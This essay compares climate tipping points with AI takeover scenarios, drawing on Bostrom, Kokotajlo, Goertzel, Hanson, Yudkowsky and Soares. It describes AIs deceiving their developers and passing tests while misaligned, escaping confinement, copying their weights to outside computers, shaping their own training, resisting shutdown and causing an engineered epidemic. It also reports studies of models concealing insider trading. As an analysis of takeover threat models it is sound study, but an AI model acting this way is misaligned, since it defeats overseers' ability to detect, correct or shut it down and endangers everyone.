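# Fast AI takeover scenarios in which losing control and catastrophe nearly coincide

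## Commitment and realization, in ice sheets and in AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes. Writers disagree about how it might happen and about its timing. In some scenarios people lose control only days or months before the damage becomes obvious, while in others they lose it gradually and visibly over decades.

The timing of commitment and realization helps to tell such accounts apart. Commitment, or the point of no return, is the moment after which no action still open to humans is likely to prevent the outcome. Realization is the period in which the outcome happens. The interval is the time from commitment to the first unmistakable harm. If it is long, people may live for years before they see an outcome they can no longer prevent. It can also be negative, when serious harm appears while people could still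 prevent the rest.

### The ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica

Ice sheets are a well-studied case of a long interval between commitment and realization. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on warming thresholds beyond which change in some part of the climate system sustains itself. For the Greenland ice sheet, they estimate a threshold of about 1.5°C above preindustrial temperatures (0.8 to 3°C) and a collapse time of about 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000). For West Antarctica, they give the same central estimate for the threshold (1 to 3°C) and a collapse time of about 2,000 years (500 to 13,000). They have high confidence in the thresholds and medium confidence in the timescales. The further warming goes past the threshold, the faster the ice disappears.

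As the surface of Greenland's ice sheet melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air, where it melts faster. Below a critical height, the ice loss continues even if warming stops. West Antarctica works differently because most of its ice rests on ground far below sea level, which in places slopes downward inland. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the ground and starts to float. When this line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, more ice flows out to sea, and the line retreats further.

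Human emissions can start either process within decades, but the physics of the ice then makes it unfold slowly. Other parts of the climate can change much faster. The same review estimates that deep mixing of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas could collapse in about 10 years once warming passes roughly 1.8°C. Points of no return therefore do not all involve the long delay seen in ice sheets.

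Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, widened the estimated range for Greenland's threshold to 0.8–3.4°C of warming after a modelling study found near-complete melting at 3.2 to 3.4°C. For West Antarctica, they judge that the old lower bound of 1°C may be too high to be a safe long-term limit, and propose 0.5°C as a precaution. Warming is now around 1.3 to 1.4°C, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*. Both ice sheets are therefore past their lowest estimated thresholds but have not quite reached the central estimates.

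In the 2025 assessment, Greenland still melts over millennia, but West Antarctica could lose its ice sooner than the central figure suggests. The assessment cites a comparison of 16 ice-flow models under high emissions. In the highest result, West Antarctic retreat contributed to a sea-level rise of 4.4 metres by 2300. The West Antarctic sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. A 4.4-metre rise by 2300 would bring much of the damage within three centuries.

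### Why melting does not reveal commitment

Observers cannot tell from melting alone whether ice is committed to further loss. Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk quickly and visibly since the 1970s, yet Armstrong McKay and colleagues do not class it as a tipping element, because the loss would stop if warming stopped. Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, which is consistent with the ice sheet being on either side of its threshold. Specialists with the same data disagree about the Amundsen Sea sector of West Antarctica. One modelling study from 2024 suggests that it may already have tipped, and another from 2023 finds that it has not. Researchers have found statistical warning signs in ice cores from western Greenland, but these indicate that a threshold lies ahead without showing when the ice will cross it. The threshold will probably become apparent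 only after the ice has crossed it, according to Live Science's *Global warming is forcing Earth's systems toward 'doom loop' tipping points*.

Crossing the threshold also does not yet commit the ice sheet to collapse. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) used two independent ice-sheet models to simulate a century of warming up to 2100, followed by cooling at various speeds to various final temperatures, and tracked the ice for 100,000 years. The threshold for abrupt loss was 1.7°C in one model and 2.3°C in the other. But ice responds so slowly that a hot century does limited damage, and the sheet survived in both models if warming fell back to 1.5°C or less by 2200, regardless of the peak, even when it exceeded 6°C.

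Sea level rises more when temperatures take longer to come back down. When the cooling took up to 1,000 years and ended near today's climate, Greenland's contribution to sea level stayed below 2 metres. When it took 5,000 years in one model, or 10,000 in the other, the whole sheet could melt before regrowing, raising sea level by about 7 metres in the meantime. In one of the models, the ice also did not fully recover if the final temperature was within about half a degree of the threshold.

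These simulations are coarse, with grid cells 16 to 20 kilometres wide, and the two models differ on whether a partly melted Greenland can be stable. But both produce the main result, which depends more on how slowly the ice changes than on fine detail. In *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) accept the same possibility for slow systems generally, but call it "fleeting" because it ends once the system has finished tipping.

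The cooling is the least certain step, because it would take carbon removal on a scale that Armstrong McKay and colleagues still describe as hypothetical. The date of commitment therefore depends on what people are able to do as well as on the ice. Commitment comes at about the time warming crosses the threshold for good if carbon removal on that scale never becomes available, but may come a century or more later if it does.

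### A formal point of no return

Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, built this dependence into a definition. They asked when, at the latest, the world has to start cutting emissions in order to stay below a given temperature in 2100. The answer needs three inputs: a temperature target ΔT_max, a probability β of meeting it, and a policy. Their policy is a steady rise in the share of non-fossil energy, beginning in year t_s and growing by m₁ a year until emissions reach zero. They fitted a simplified random model to the output of dozens of climate simulations, ran it many times for each starting year, and counted how often warming in 2100 stayed below the target. The point of no return is the earliest starting year that fails:

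t* = min { t_s : P(ΔT_2100 ≤ ΔT_max | t_s, m₁) < β }

Put the other way round, the year before t* is the last in which the chosen action still meets the target with the chosen probability. For the 2°C target, with no removal of carbon dioxide from the air, the results were these:

| Action taken from the starting year | β = 50% | β = 67% | β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fossil share rises 2 percentage points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 |
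| Non-fossil share rises 5 percentage points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 |

Every cell uses the same physics, but the dates span thirty years, and no physical event marks any of them. The point of no return is 2026 for someone who thinks that only moderate policies are realistic and wants to be 90% safe, and 2056 for someone who counts an overnight halt as possible and accepts even odds.

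The definition also applies to AI. The target is for humans to keep the ability to correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The policy is the strongest action that people could start at a given time, such as halting the training of new systems, withdrawing those in use or switching off data centres. Commitment is then the last date at which starting that action would keep humans in control with probability β. Setting β to one half corresponds to "probably" in the definition at the start.

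The AI version is much harder to use for two reasons. First, Aengenheyster and colleagues could count simulation runs, but no one has a tested model of AI development to run, so β rests on judgement. Second, the list of available actions does not stay fixed. Unlike carbon dioxide, which does not react to climate policy, a capable AI system with aims of its own might react to plans to shut it down by copying itself elsewhere or making itself too useful to remove. The last workable date would then become earlier while people were still discussing the plans.

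### Kokotajlo's argument about the date of takeover

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same point without the mathematics in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written for people planning careers in reducing the risks of AI. A plan that takes a long time to produce results is useless if the planner has lost all influence over events by then. These people therefore need to forecast when that influence will disappear, which may be years before AIs hold political power. It may even be before the usual milestones, such as the deployment of a superhuman AI or a doubling of world output within four years.

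Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI still confined to its test environment. No one knows how to align it (give it the goals its developers intend). Other groups will soon build their own, there is no time to persuade them of the danger, and the only defence against their systems would be another unaligned AI. Conquest might still take years, but he thinks it is already too late to prevent it.

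The second example involves many weak, narrow AIs rather than a superhuman system. They have spread through the economy, their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe, and the money they earn has created too much political opposition for anyone to slow the process down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public argument so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI has broken up or become worse at finding the truth.

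To support the argument, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord on existential risks (extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilization). Ord observed that the effects of climate change are very delayed, so the world might be past the point of no return well before the catastrophe. He advised people to "focus on the time of action". Kokotajlo also allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that this loss may already have begun.

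The argument is sound as a point about planning, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. The examples are more doubtful. Kokotajlo's point of no return is the date when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their influence, and those people are a small group. In his second example, a government could still order a halt but chooses not to, much as a government in 2040 could in principle stop all emissions overnight. Strictly, an action is still open if someone has the power to take it, and on that reading the second and third examples come before commitment. Political opposition can also weaken quickly after a bad accident, while a melted ice sheet takes thousands of years to regrow. The first example is stronger because the obstacle is time.

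The strict reading is also flawed, because an action that no one will ever take prevents nothing. It seems best to date commitment to when governments and developers lose the power to prevent the outcome, and to note separately where unwillingness to act would make the effective date earlier.

### Four dates, worked through for Greenland

Comparing cases requires four dates: the first chance to act, commitment, realization, and the point when the damage is complete.

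| Date | Meaning | Greenland |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | The first public sign of danger with good evidence behind it | 2008 at the latest, when a review of climate tipping points included the ice sheet |
| Commitment | The moment after which no action still open would probably prevent the outcome | Possibly the 2030s if large-scale cooling stays out of reach; the 2100s or later if it becomes available |
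| First unmistakable harm | Damage that informed observers can neither dismiss nor blame on something else | A metre of sea-level rise from Greenland: about 1,400 years after collapse begins at the central pace, about 140 at the fastest |
| Completed catastrophe | The outcome has fully happened | The ice is gone and the sea about 7 metres higher, 1,000 to 15,000 years after collapse begins |

For Greenland, the warning window, from the first date to the second, is at least two decades and perhaps two centuries. The interval, from the second date to the third, ranges from more than a century to more than a millennium. The figures for a metre of sea-level rise come from spreading 7 metres evenly over the collapse time, but real melting would be less regular.

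The third row is the least secure. Greenland has supplied more than a fifth of observed sea-level rise since 2002, and about 30 centimetres from its ice may be unavoidable regardless of emissions. The interval is negative if a flood made slightly worse by that water counts as unmistakable harm, and very long if the threshold is a metre of sea-level rise. No threshold is neutral, but one set too low would count harm that occurs even if the ice sheet never collapses. Bochow and colleagues found that an overshoot the ice sheet survives can still raise sea level by several metres for a time. AI raises the same difficulty, because an accident involving an AI system is evidence of a takeover only if ordinary error or misuse cannot explain it.

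By definition, nothing people do during the interval is likely to prevent the outcome, so time to prevent it has to come from the warning window. The length of the interval still matters, partly because nobody knows the date of commitment exactly. If visible harm comes decades after the best estimate of that date, the estimate may be wrong, and what people do in those decades may still prevent the outcome. People can also often change how the outcome unfolds. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that bringing warming back below 1°C next century could spread 3 metres of sea-level rise over one or two thousand years, even if parts of the polar ice sheets have tipped. The article contrasts this with 3 metres early next century on current emissions. That date is much earlier than the collapse times above would suggest, but the ice-sheet models also show slower melting after a return to lower temperatures.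 Coastal cities could use the extra time to move. A takeover with an interval of a few days would leave no time for any of this.

A long interval has a cost too. While nothing bad is visible, it is easy to believe that there is still time to act.

### Takeoff, takeover and misalignment

A fast takeoff does not by itself settle how long the interval between losing control and catastrophe will be, though discussions of AI risk often treat it as if it did. Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far above it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Takeover is the loss of human control to AI systems. A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. For example, developers might train a system on human ratings to make it helpful, and end up with one that seeks high ratings by any means.

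Each of the three can occur without the others. A takeoff of a few weeks could produce systems that do what their developers want, in which case no takeover follows. A misaligned system may be too weak to threaten anyone. Humans might also lose control without a fast takeoff, as in accounts of gradual disempowerment, where institutions come to depend on AI over decades.

A very fast takeoff can still leave a long interval between commitment and realization, because takeoff speed measures how quickly ability grows, while the interval depends on what happens after humans can no longer stop the outcome. Suppose a misaligned system passes human ability within a week and copies itself to more places than anyone can search. Commitment may come in that same week. But the system still runs on electricity and chips that human workers supply, and an open attack would cut off that supply. It would have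 good reason to remain useful until machines could do the workers' jobs, which might take years.

The opposite combination is also possible. AI capabilities might grow over fifteen years, with every stage visible, while people remain able to switch the systems off. If people then lose that ability everywhere at once, commitment and harm would occur on the same day. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a gradual takeoff that ends suddenly in roughly this way.

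A fast takeoff would more directly shorten the warning window, because weaker systems, whose misbehaviour might have alerted people, would exist only briefly before stronger ones arrived. But this effect is limited, since credible warnings can come from theory and experiment long before a takeoff starts, as the warning about Greenland came before its threshold.

The interval is short only if the AI can also do enormous harm with means already within its reach and gains little by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scenario, in which an AI prepares in secret and then strikes, fits the first assumption but complicates the second, because the AI waits until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The interval is close to zero if humans could still have stopped the AI at any time up to the strike, but it is as long as the secret preparations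 if humans lost that chance when the preparations began.

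## Bostrom's 2014 scenario: hidden preparation, then a strike

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the idea of AI takeover to a wide readership, Bostrom describes a scenario in which one project builds one AI, whose goals conflict with human interests. The AI then takes over in four phases. Bostrom's account is detailed enough to show roughly when people lose their last chance to act.

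In the first phase, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a seed AI, a system that can improve its own design. At first it relies on them for most of its progress, but it gradually does more of the work itself. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins once the AI is better at designing AI than the researchers are. Each improvement then helps it find the next one, and by the end of this phase it far exceeds humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research.

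The AI then prepares in secret. It works out a plan for reaching its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from the programmers, who could still shut it down. If they keep it on an isolated computer, it might persuade one of them to connect it to the internet, or find a security flaw. Once outside, it can gather money, computing power and human helpers without attracting attention.

The AI begins to act openly once it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might kill people directly with weapons it has prepared, or cover the Earth with factories and power stations until people can no longer live there. Bostrom offers these details as illustrations, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than he could.

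### Where commitment falls

The AI's reasons for secrecy show when commitment happens. When the AI begins preparing, it has to hide because people could still shut it down if they discovered what it was doing. They can therefore still prevent the takeover, although they see no reason to. By the time the AI acts openly, it has stopped hiding because nobody can stop it any more. Commitment must come between these two points, perhaps on the day when enough copies are running on computers that the developers don't know about. Nobody outside the system would notice anything unusual that day.

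This reasoning assumes the AI judges its own position correctly. An overconfident AI might strike too early and lose, which would give people a clear warning.

| Date | In Bostrom's scenario |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | Theoretical arguments published before the AI exists; its own behaviour supplies no warning |
| Commitment | During covert preparation, once shutting down the original system would no longer remove the AI |
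| First unmistakable harm | The start of open action |
| Completed catastrophe | Perhaps days later if the AI attacks people directly, and years later if its factories crowd them out |

The interval between losing control and catastrophe is the part of the covert phase that remains after the AI commits to a takeover. Its length depends on what the AI gains and risks by waiting. Waiting could raise its chance of success, but it also gives people more time to discover what the AI is doing and rivals more time to build something that could oppose it. The developers might also replace it with a newer model.

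*A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that an AI could be patient because it does not age and can plan over periods that humans hardly consider. That is plausible for an AI with no competitors, but harder to believe when several companies are trying to build something better, because an AI that waits for decades would probably have to deal with many successors. Bostrom's scenario is thus compatible with a wait of days or decades before the strike, although readers often remember it as a sudden catastrophe.

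### Three takeoff speeds

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He expected that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive. In a fast takeoff people would have almost no time to deliberate, so their fate would depend on "preparations previously put into place". In practice they might lose their chance to influence it before the takeoff began, though for a few more hours someone might still be able to switch the system off.

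He explains the speed with a simple relation:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (the effort each further gain requires). While humans contribute most of that skilled effort, O and the rate of progress change slowly. After the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes most of it, so O grows with I.

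Suppose O = cI, where c is a constant. If R is also constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every (R ln 2)/c units of time. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, so that each gain is harder than the last, growth is linear. Self-improvement therefore produces an explosion only if the remaining problems do not get harder too quickly. When Bostrom wrote, no one knew how R would behave near human level, and his equation does not determine this.

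### Why the leader's head start matters

Takeoff speed also affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the leading project's head start over its nearest competitor. If the takeoff lasts a week and the competitor is six months behind, the leader finishes long before anyone else begins. If it lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it together despite a six-month gap.

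In a moderate takeoff, one project might or might not get far ahead of the others. In Bostrom's example, the leader needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A competitor six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished.

To judge what leads are realistic, Bostrom tabulated technology races of the twentieth century. He found that the second country usually followed the first within a few months to a few years. Three of the races, with the leads worked out from test and launch dates, show the range:

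| Technology | First country | Second country | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

The length of these leads depends partly on definitions. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until 1955, which would make the lead three years. The races also involved governments with large secret programmes, whereas AI companies publish some of their research, hire each other's staff and sell access to their systems. Only months seem to separate the leading developers today. A lead of months would be enough for dominance in a fast takeoff and possibly in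 a moderate one.

### Kokotajlo's argument for gradual takeoffs

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, which is how Christiano had described a gradual takeoff. On that assumption, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would at some point be able to take over the world. The leader might still be too cautious or too ethical to try.

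His evidence came from military history. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was once enough, then a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster.

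A simple calculation shows why he thought so. Let capability double every d months, and let a competitor follow the same path L months behind the leader. The leader's capability is then greater by a factor of

2^(L/d)

For a lead of three months:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The same head start that gives a 19% advantage when progress is slow gives an eightfold advantage when it is fast, with no sudden jump in either case.

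The weak step is the assumption that L stays the same while d falls. Kokotajlo had expected the leader to keep its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's published work, which would increase its stock of private ideas. He withdrew this part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay three years ahead.

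He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each accelerates under its own power, the gap in metres grows while the gap in seconds stays the same. But if 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars, which represents research that anyone can use, the gap in metres grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

This correction changes the table a good deal. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, and the lead shrinks in proportion from three months to about a week, the advantage is 2^(0.25/1), or 1.19 times, the same as before the acceleration. A faster pace helps the leader only if most of its progress comes from inside the project. Kokotajlo still thought that a company producing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an edge.

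Even with a fixed L, the formula leaves out leaks, theft and imitation, although following a known path is usually easier than finding it. Kokotajlo replied that spies and defectors are still human and would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with the research. That seems right for people who carry secrets out of a building, but less so if AI systems do the hacking. The formula also compares the leader with only one competitor at a time. If ten competitors each have an eighth of the leader's capability and can combine their efforts, together they have 1.25 times the leader's capability.

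The gap between capability and power is larger. An AI that does research twice as fast as its rival does not automatically have twice the weapons, factories or political influence. It must first put its discoveries to use, which takes materials, machines and people's cooperation. However, small groups have sometimes taken control of much larger ones. Kokotajlo imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, gaining influence over the United States government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it. This route would require less raw capability and might leave few signs of when commitment occurred.

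By the time of the review he had come to care less about decisive strategic advantage and more about points of no return. Either can occur without the other. An AI may be far ahead of every competitor while its developers can still cut its power, so the point of no return has not been reached. An AI may also be beyond the reach of any human action and still be unable to dominate the world, for instance because another AI is equally strong.

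### The treacherous turn

The covert phase depends on the AI behaving well until it can win. The AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and then strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn.

Two more general claims from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) support the idea. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI that wants something its developers would object to thus has a reason to avoid correction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that revealing such a goal would be self-defeating while humans control deployment, modification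 and shutdown. During that time, an AI that wants to survive does better by behaving well, whatever it intends to do later.

This is why tests might provide no warning. The odds that a system is misaligned, after it has passed a test, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(pass | misaligned) / P(pass | aligned)

If a misaligned system recognizes every test and always passes, both probabilities equal one, and a developer who begins with even odds still has even odds after a million successful tests. But if the misaligned system has a 1% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, and an aligned system never fails, the misaligned system has only about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 in a row. A perfect record is then strong evidence of safety. The argument therefore requires a system that deceives almost perfectly or can tell when a failure would have no consequences.

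Early systems make mistakes because they are incompetent, and the mistakes become rarer as the systems improve. This trend can also mislead developers into concluding that smarter AI is safer, which is true only until the AI is smart enough to act against them successfully.

Bostrom also describes a version without any earlier deception. An AI trained to make people smile may honestly try to please them while that is its only way to get smiles, and discover only later that it could get more by controlling their facial muscles. Anyone who examined its thoughts before then would find no hidden plan, because none would exist yet. The covert phase could be very short, since it would begin only when the AI already had dangerous abilities.

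### Goertzel's reply: the system would stumble first

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the open-source project OpenCog, accepts much of Bostrom's picture and expects the step from human-level AI to a world-transforming one to take well under 16 years. He disagrees about what such a system would do. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he grants that no one can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. In his view, Bostrom repeatedly shows that a disaster is possible and then writes as though it were probable. Goertzel argues that AIs will not have goals drawn at random from all possible goals, because people will design and teach them.

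Later discussions contrast the treacherous turn with a "sordid stumble", a view they attribute to Goertzel, in which a badly aligned AI would show its bad goals before it could hide them well. Deceiving people over a long period requires understanding what they want, what they can observe and how they would react. A system would presumably gain this understanding gradually, and its early attempts at deception would be poor.

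The disagreement is largely about timing. A stumble can happen only while the AI acts on bad goals but cannot yet conceal them. If that period lasts years, people have many chances to notice, but in a takeoff of a few hours it might last minutes. Goertzel's reply is therefore much stronger against a gradual takeoff than against the fast one in Bostrom's book. It is also weak against the AI that changes its behaviour only when a new option appears, because that system has nothing to reveal early on.

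Goertzel suggested experimenting on AIs below human level to find the conditions under which they turn on their makers. Researchers have since done such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, finds good evidence that models can deceive when instructed and some evidence that they do so spontaneously. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio under pressure received an insider tip. It sometims hid its use of the tip when reporting to its manager, but wrote down its intention to hide it in reasoning that the researchers could read. Outside the laboratory, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) records similarly clumsy cases, including an agent that posed as another model for seven hours before it confessed.

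These results support Goertzel on one point, since systems too weak to take over anything have shown deception that people could detect. They are weaker evidence on whether detecting deception would lead to safety. Successful deceptions go undiscovered, so the known cases cannot show how many there were. Developers may also respond to a stumble by training the model until the visible fault disappears. That might correct the model's goal or only teach the model to hide it better, and its later good behaviour would look the same in both cases. A stumble gives people more time to act only if they take it seriously and find out whether the training corrected the goal or hid it.

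Goertzel also doubts that a superintelligence would protect its original goals. He argues that in a struggle among powerful AIs, the winners would be those willing to create successors very different from themselves, and that a fixed goal would hold an AI back. This may be true in a world with many superintelligences, but Bostrom's AI has no equals and needs to keep its goal only until it has won.

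### Hanson's reply: no one would be that far ahead

The economist Robin Hanson disputes a different part of the scenario, the assumption that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. In 2008 he debated this at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky defended the possibility of "foom", in which one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond everything else. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way, without a dramatic advantage for whoever came first.

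In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one, and that citations of academic papers show the same pattern in every field. He therefore thinks AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to come without much warning. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discuss another reason for doubt, which is that firms are already superintelligent, in the sense that they can do things no individual can, but improve only slowly. Hanson says history should make people assign a very low prior probability to a system suddenly improving itself enough to destroy humanity.

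Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that past innovation is a poor guide to a mind that can redesign itself. Human inventors improved their tools and institutions while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI could also improve its own mind. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species with vastly greater abilities. The comparison with firms has a similar weakness, because a company can't copy its best engineer a thousand times or rewrite how she thinks.

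These replies make rapid growth more plausible, but they do not show that it would happen in just one place. Hanson's objection still holds if several companies have systems that can improve themselves and useful methods spread between them. Kokotajlo conceded essentially the same point in his review, that shared progress shortens the leader's head start. Hanson's evidence about small improvements does not rule out a fast takeoff, since many small steps can still double capability every month. In the same conversation, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress since then makes that estimate look far too long, but an error about the date does not refute his point about how innovation spreads.

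Hanson's argument weakens the story of a lone AI that secretly outgrows everyone else. It gives less reason to expect humans to stay in control, because many AIs of similar strength might share an interest in ending that control. Kokotajlo described such a case in a comment on his own review. Powerful AIs, none of them dominant, would decide it was time to join together and overthrow the existing order, as in a coup.

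## Yudkowsky's scenarios: from deaths in one second to a slower story

Yudkowsky did not change his mind after Hanson's objections, and he later described what is probably the fastest catastrophe in the literature on AI takeover. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's) will kill everyone. One is that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

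Yudkowsky sketches one method the AI might use, in which microscopic machines copy themselves, spread around the world and act on a timer. He says "at least" and calls this a lower bound because he expects an AI that plans far better than he does to find something more effective. Death in one second is his minimum estimate of how badly people would lose, and he does not claim to know how it would happen.

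### The argument for a strike without warning

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that AI is not limited by human skill or the speed of human learning. His evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. He then argues that a sufficiently able system would need only a modest connection to the outside world, such as internet access, to build up overwhelming power independent of human infrastructure.

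People would not anticipate how the AI would take over. Yudkowsky compares them to someone in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even with correct drawings, that person could not tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics that nobody knew then.

People would not see the AI's intentions either. A system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead its developers, even about how clever it is. Training it against a detector of hostile thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

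Finally, the AI has no reason to start a fight that people can see, because they would have time to respond and every response is a small risk to the AI. It does best to strike before anyone knows there is a conflict and, if it can, to strike everyone at once. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with almost no open phase.

Most of this would fit Bostrom's slower versions equally well. The one-second ending depends on the claim that the AI can become powerful without human infrastructure. AI Impacts objects to this claim, arguing that both sides can lose a conflict and that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, since people run the power stations and make the chips.

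Yudkowsky supports the claim with analyses of nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering), which suggest that very powerful tiny machines are physically possible. He also recalls that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since discredited that doubt.

This is reasonable evidence that people underestimate what intelligence can do with limited computing power, but much weaker evidence about how long the AI would take to get from a design to a working machine. *AGI Ruin* itself points out that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be impractical, so any system that succeeds must apply what it has learned elsewhere to a problem it has never practised. Human engineers usually need many rounds of building and testing. If the AI does too, it will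 need laboratories, materials and perhaps years, and each round will give someone a chance to notice.

Even if the whole argument holds, one second is only the time between the first death and the last, and commitment comes earlier. Yudkowsky has elsewhere described an AI that hides every hostile act while its chance of success rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and strikes only when waiting longer would gain it almost nothing. At 90%, its chance may depend largely on people not knowing what it is doing, and a prompt shutdown might still stop it. Commitment therefore falls somewhere in the hidden phase, as in Bostrom's scenario, and the strike could follow minutes or years later.

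### The story of Sable

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its middle chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one of many possible illustrations. They think they can predict how a contest with a superintelligence would end without knowing the steps, much as anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without predicting the moves.

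Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and performs better the more chips it runs on. One night Galvanic runs it on 200,000 specialized chips for sixteen hours to work on famous unsolved math problems. During the run, in reasoning that nobody at Galvanic can read, Sable concludes that it could achieve more of its goals outside Galvanic's control. It also shapes its work so that the training that follows will preserve this tendency.

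Galvanic then releases Sable to business customers. Copies at different firms secretly cooperate, and Sable gets its weights (the numbers that make up the model) onto computers Galvanic does not control. It earns and steals money, recruits human helpers and hinders rival AI projects. Sable is not yet a superintelligence. It holds back from making itself much smarter because it has its own alignment problem: a smarter version might not keep its goals.

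Next, an engineered epidemic leaves its victims with cancer. Governments and companies give AI more computing power to search for treatments, and robots take over the work of people who are sick or have died. Sable eventually learns how to improve itself while keeping its goals, and becomes superintelligent. The story then returns to the technology of the 2022 scenario, tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond. Clara Collier (2025) calls them a Yudkowsky classic in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. The remaining people die as the AI's industry takes over the Earth.

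| Date | Deaths in one second (2022) | Sable (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Theoretical arguments published in advance | The same arguments, since Galvanic misses what happens during the night |
| Commitment | At some point during hidden preparation | Between the escape of the weights and the point when robots can replace human workers |
| First unmistakable harm | The strike | The epidemic, if people need not know the cause; otherwise the open takeover |
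| Completed catastrophe | Within a second of the first death | Probably years after the epidemic begins |

The story describes the first night precisely but is much less precise about what follows. The estimate of years is based on how long it would take to build enough robots to replace a large part of the workforce.

Everyone in the story can see the epidemic, but nobody knows that an AI caused it. Epidemics have happened throughout history, so a new disease is easy to explain as natural. Visible melting in Greenland, by contrast, at least directs attention to the right cause. People naturally respond to the epidemic by using more AI in medicine and industry, which strengthens the system that is killing them.

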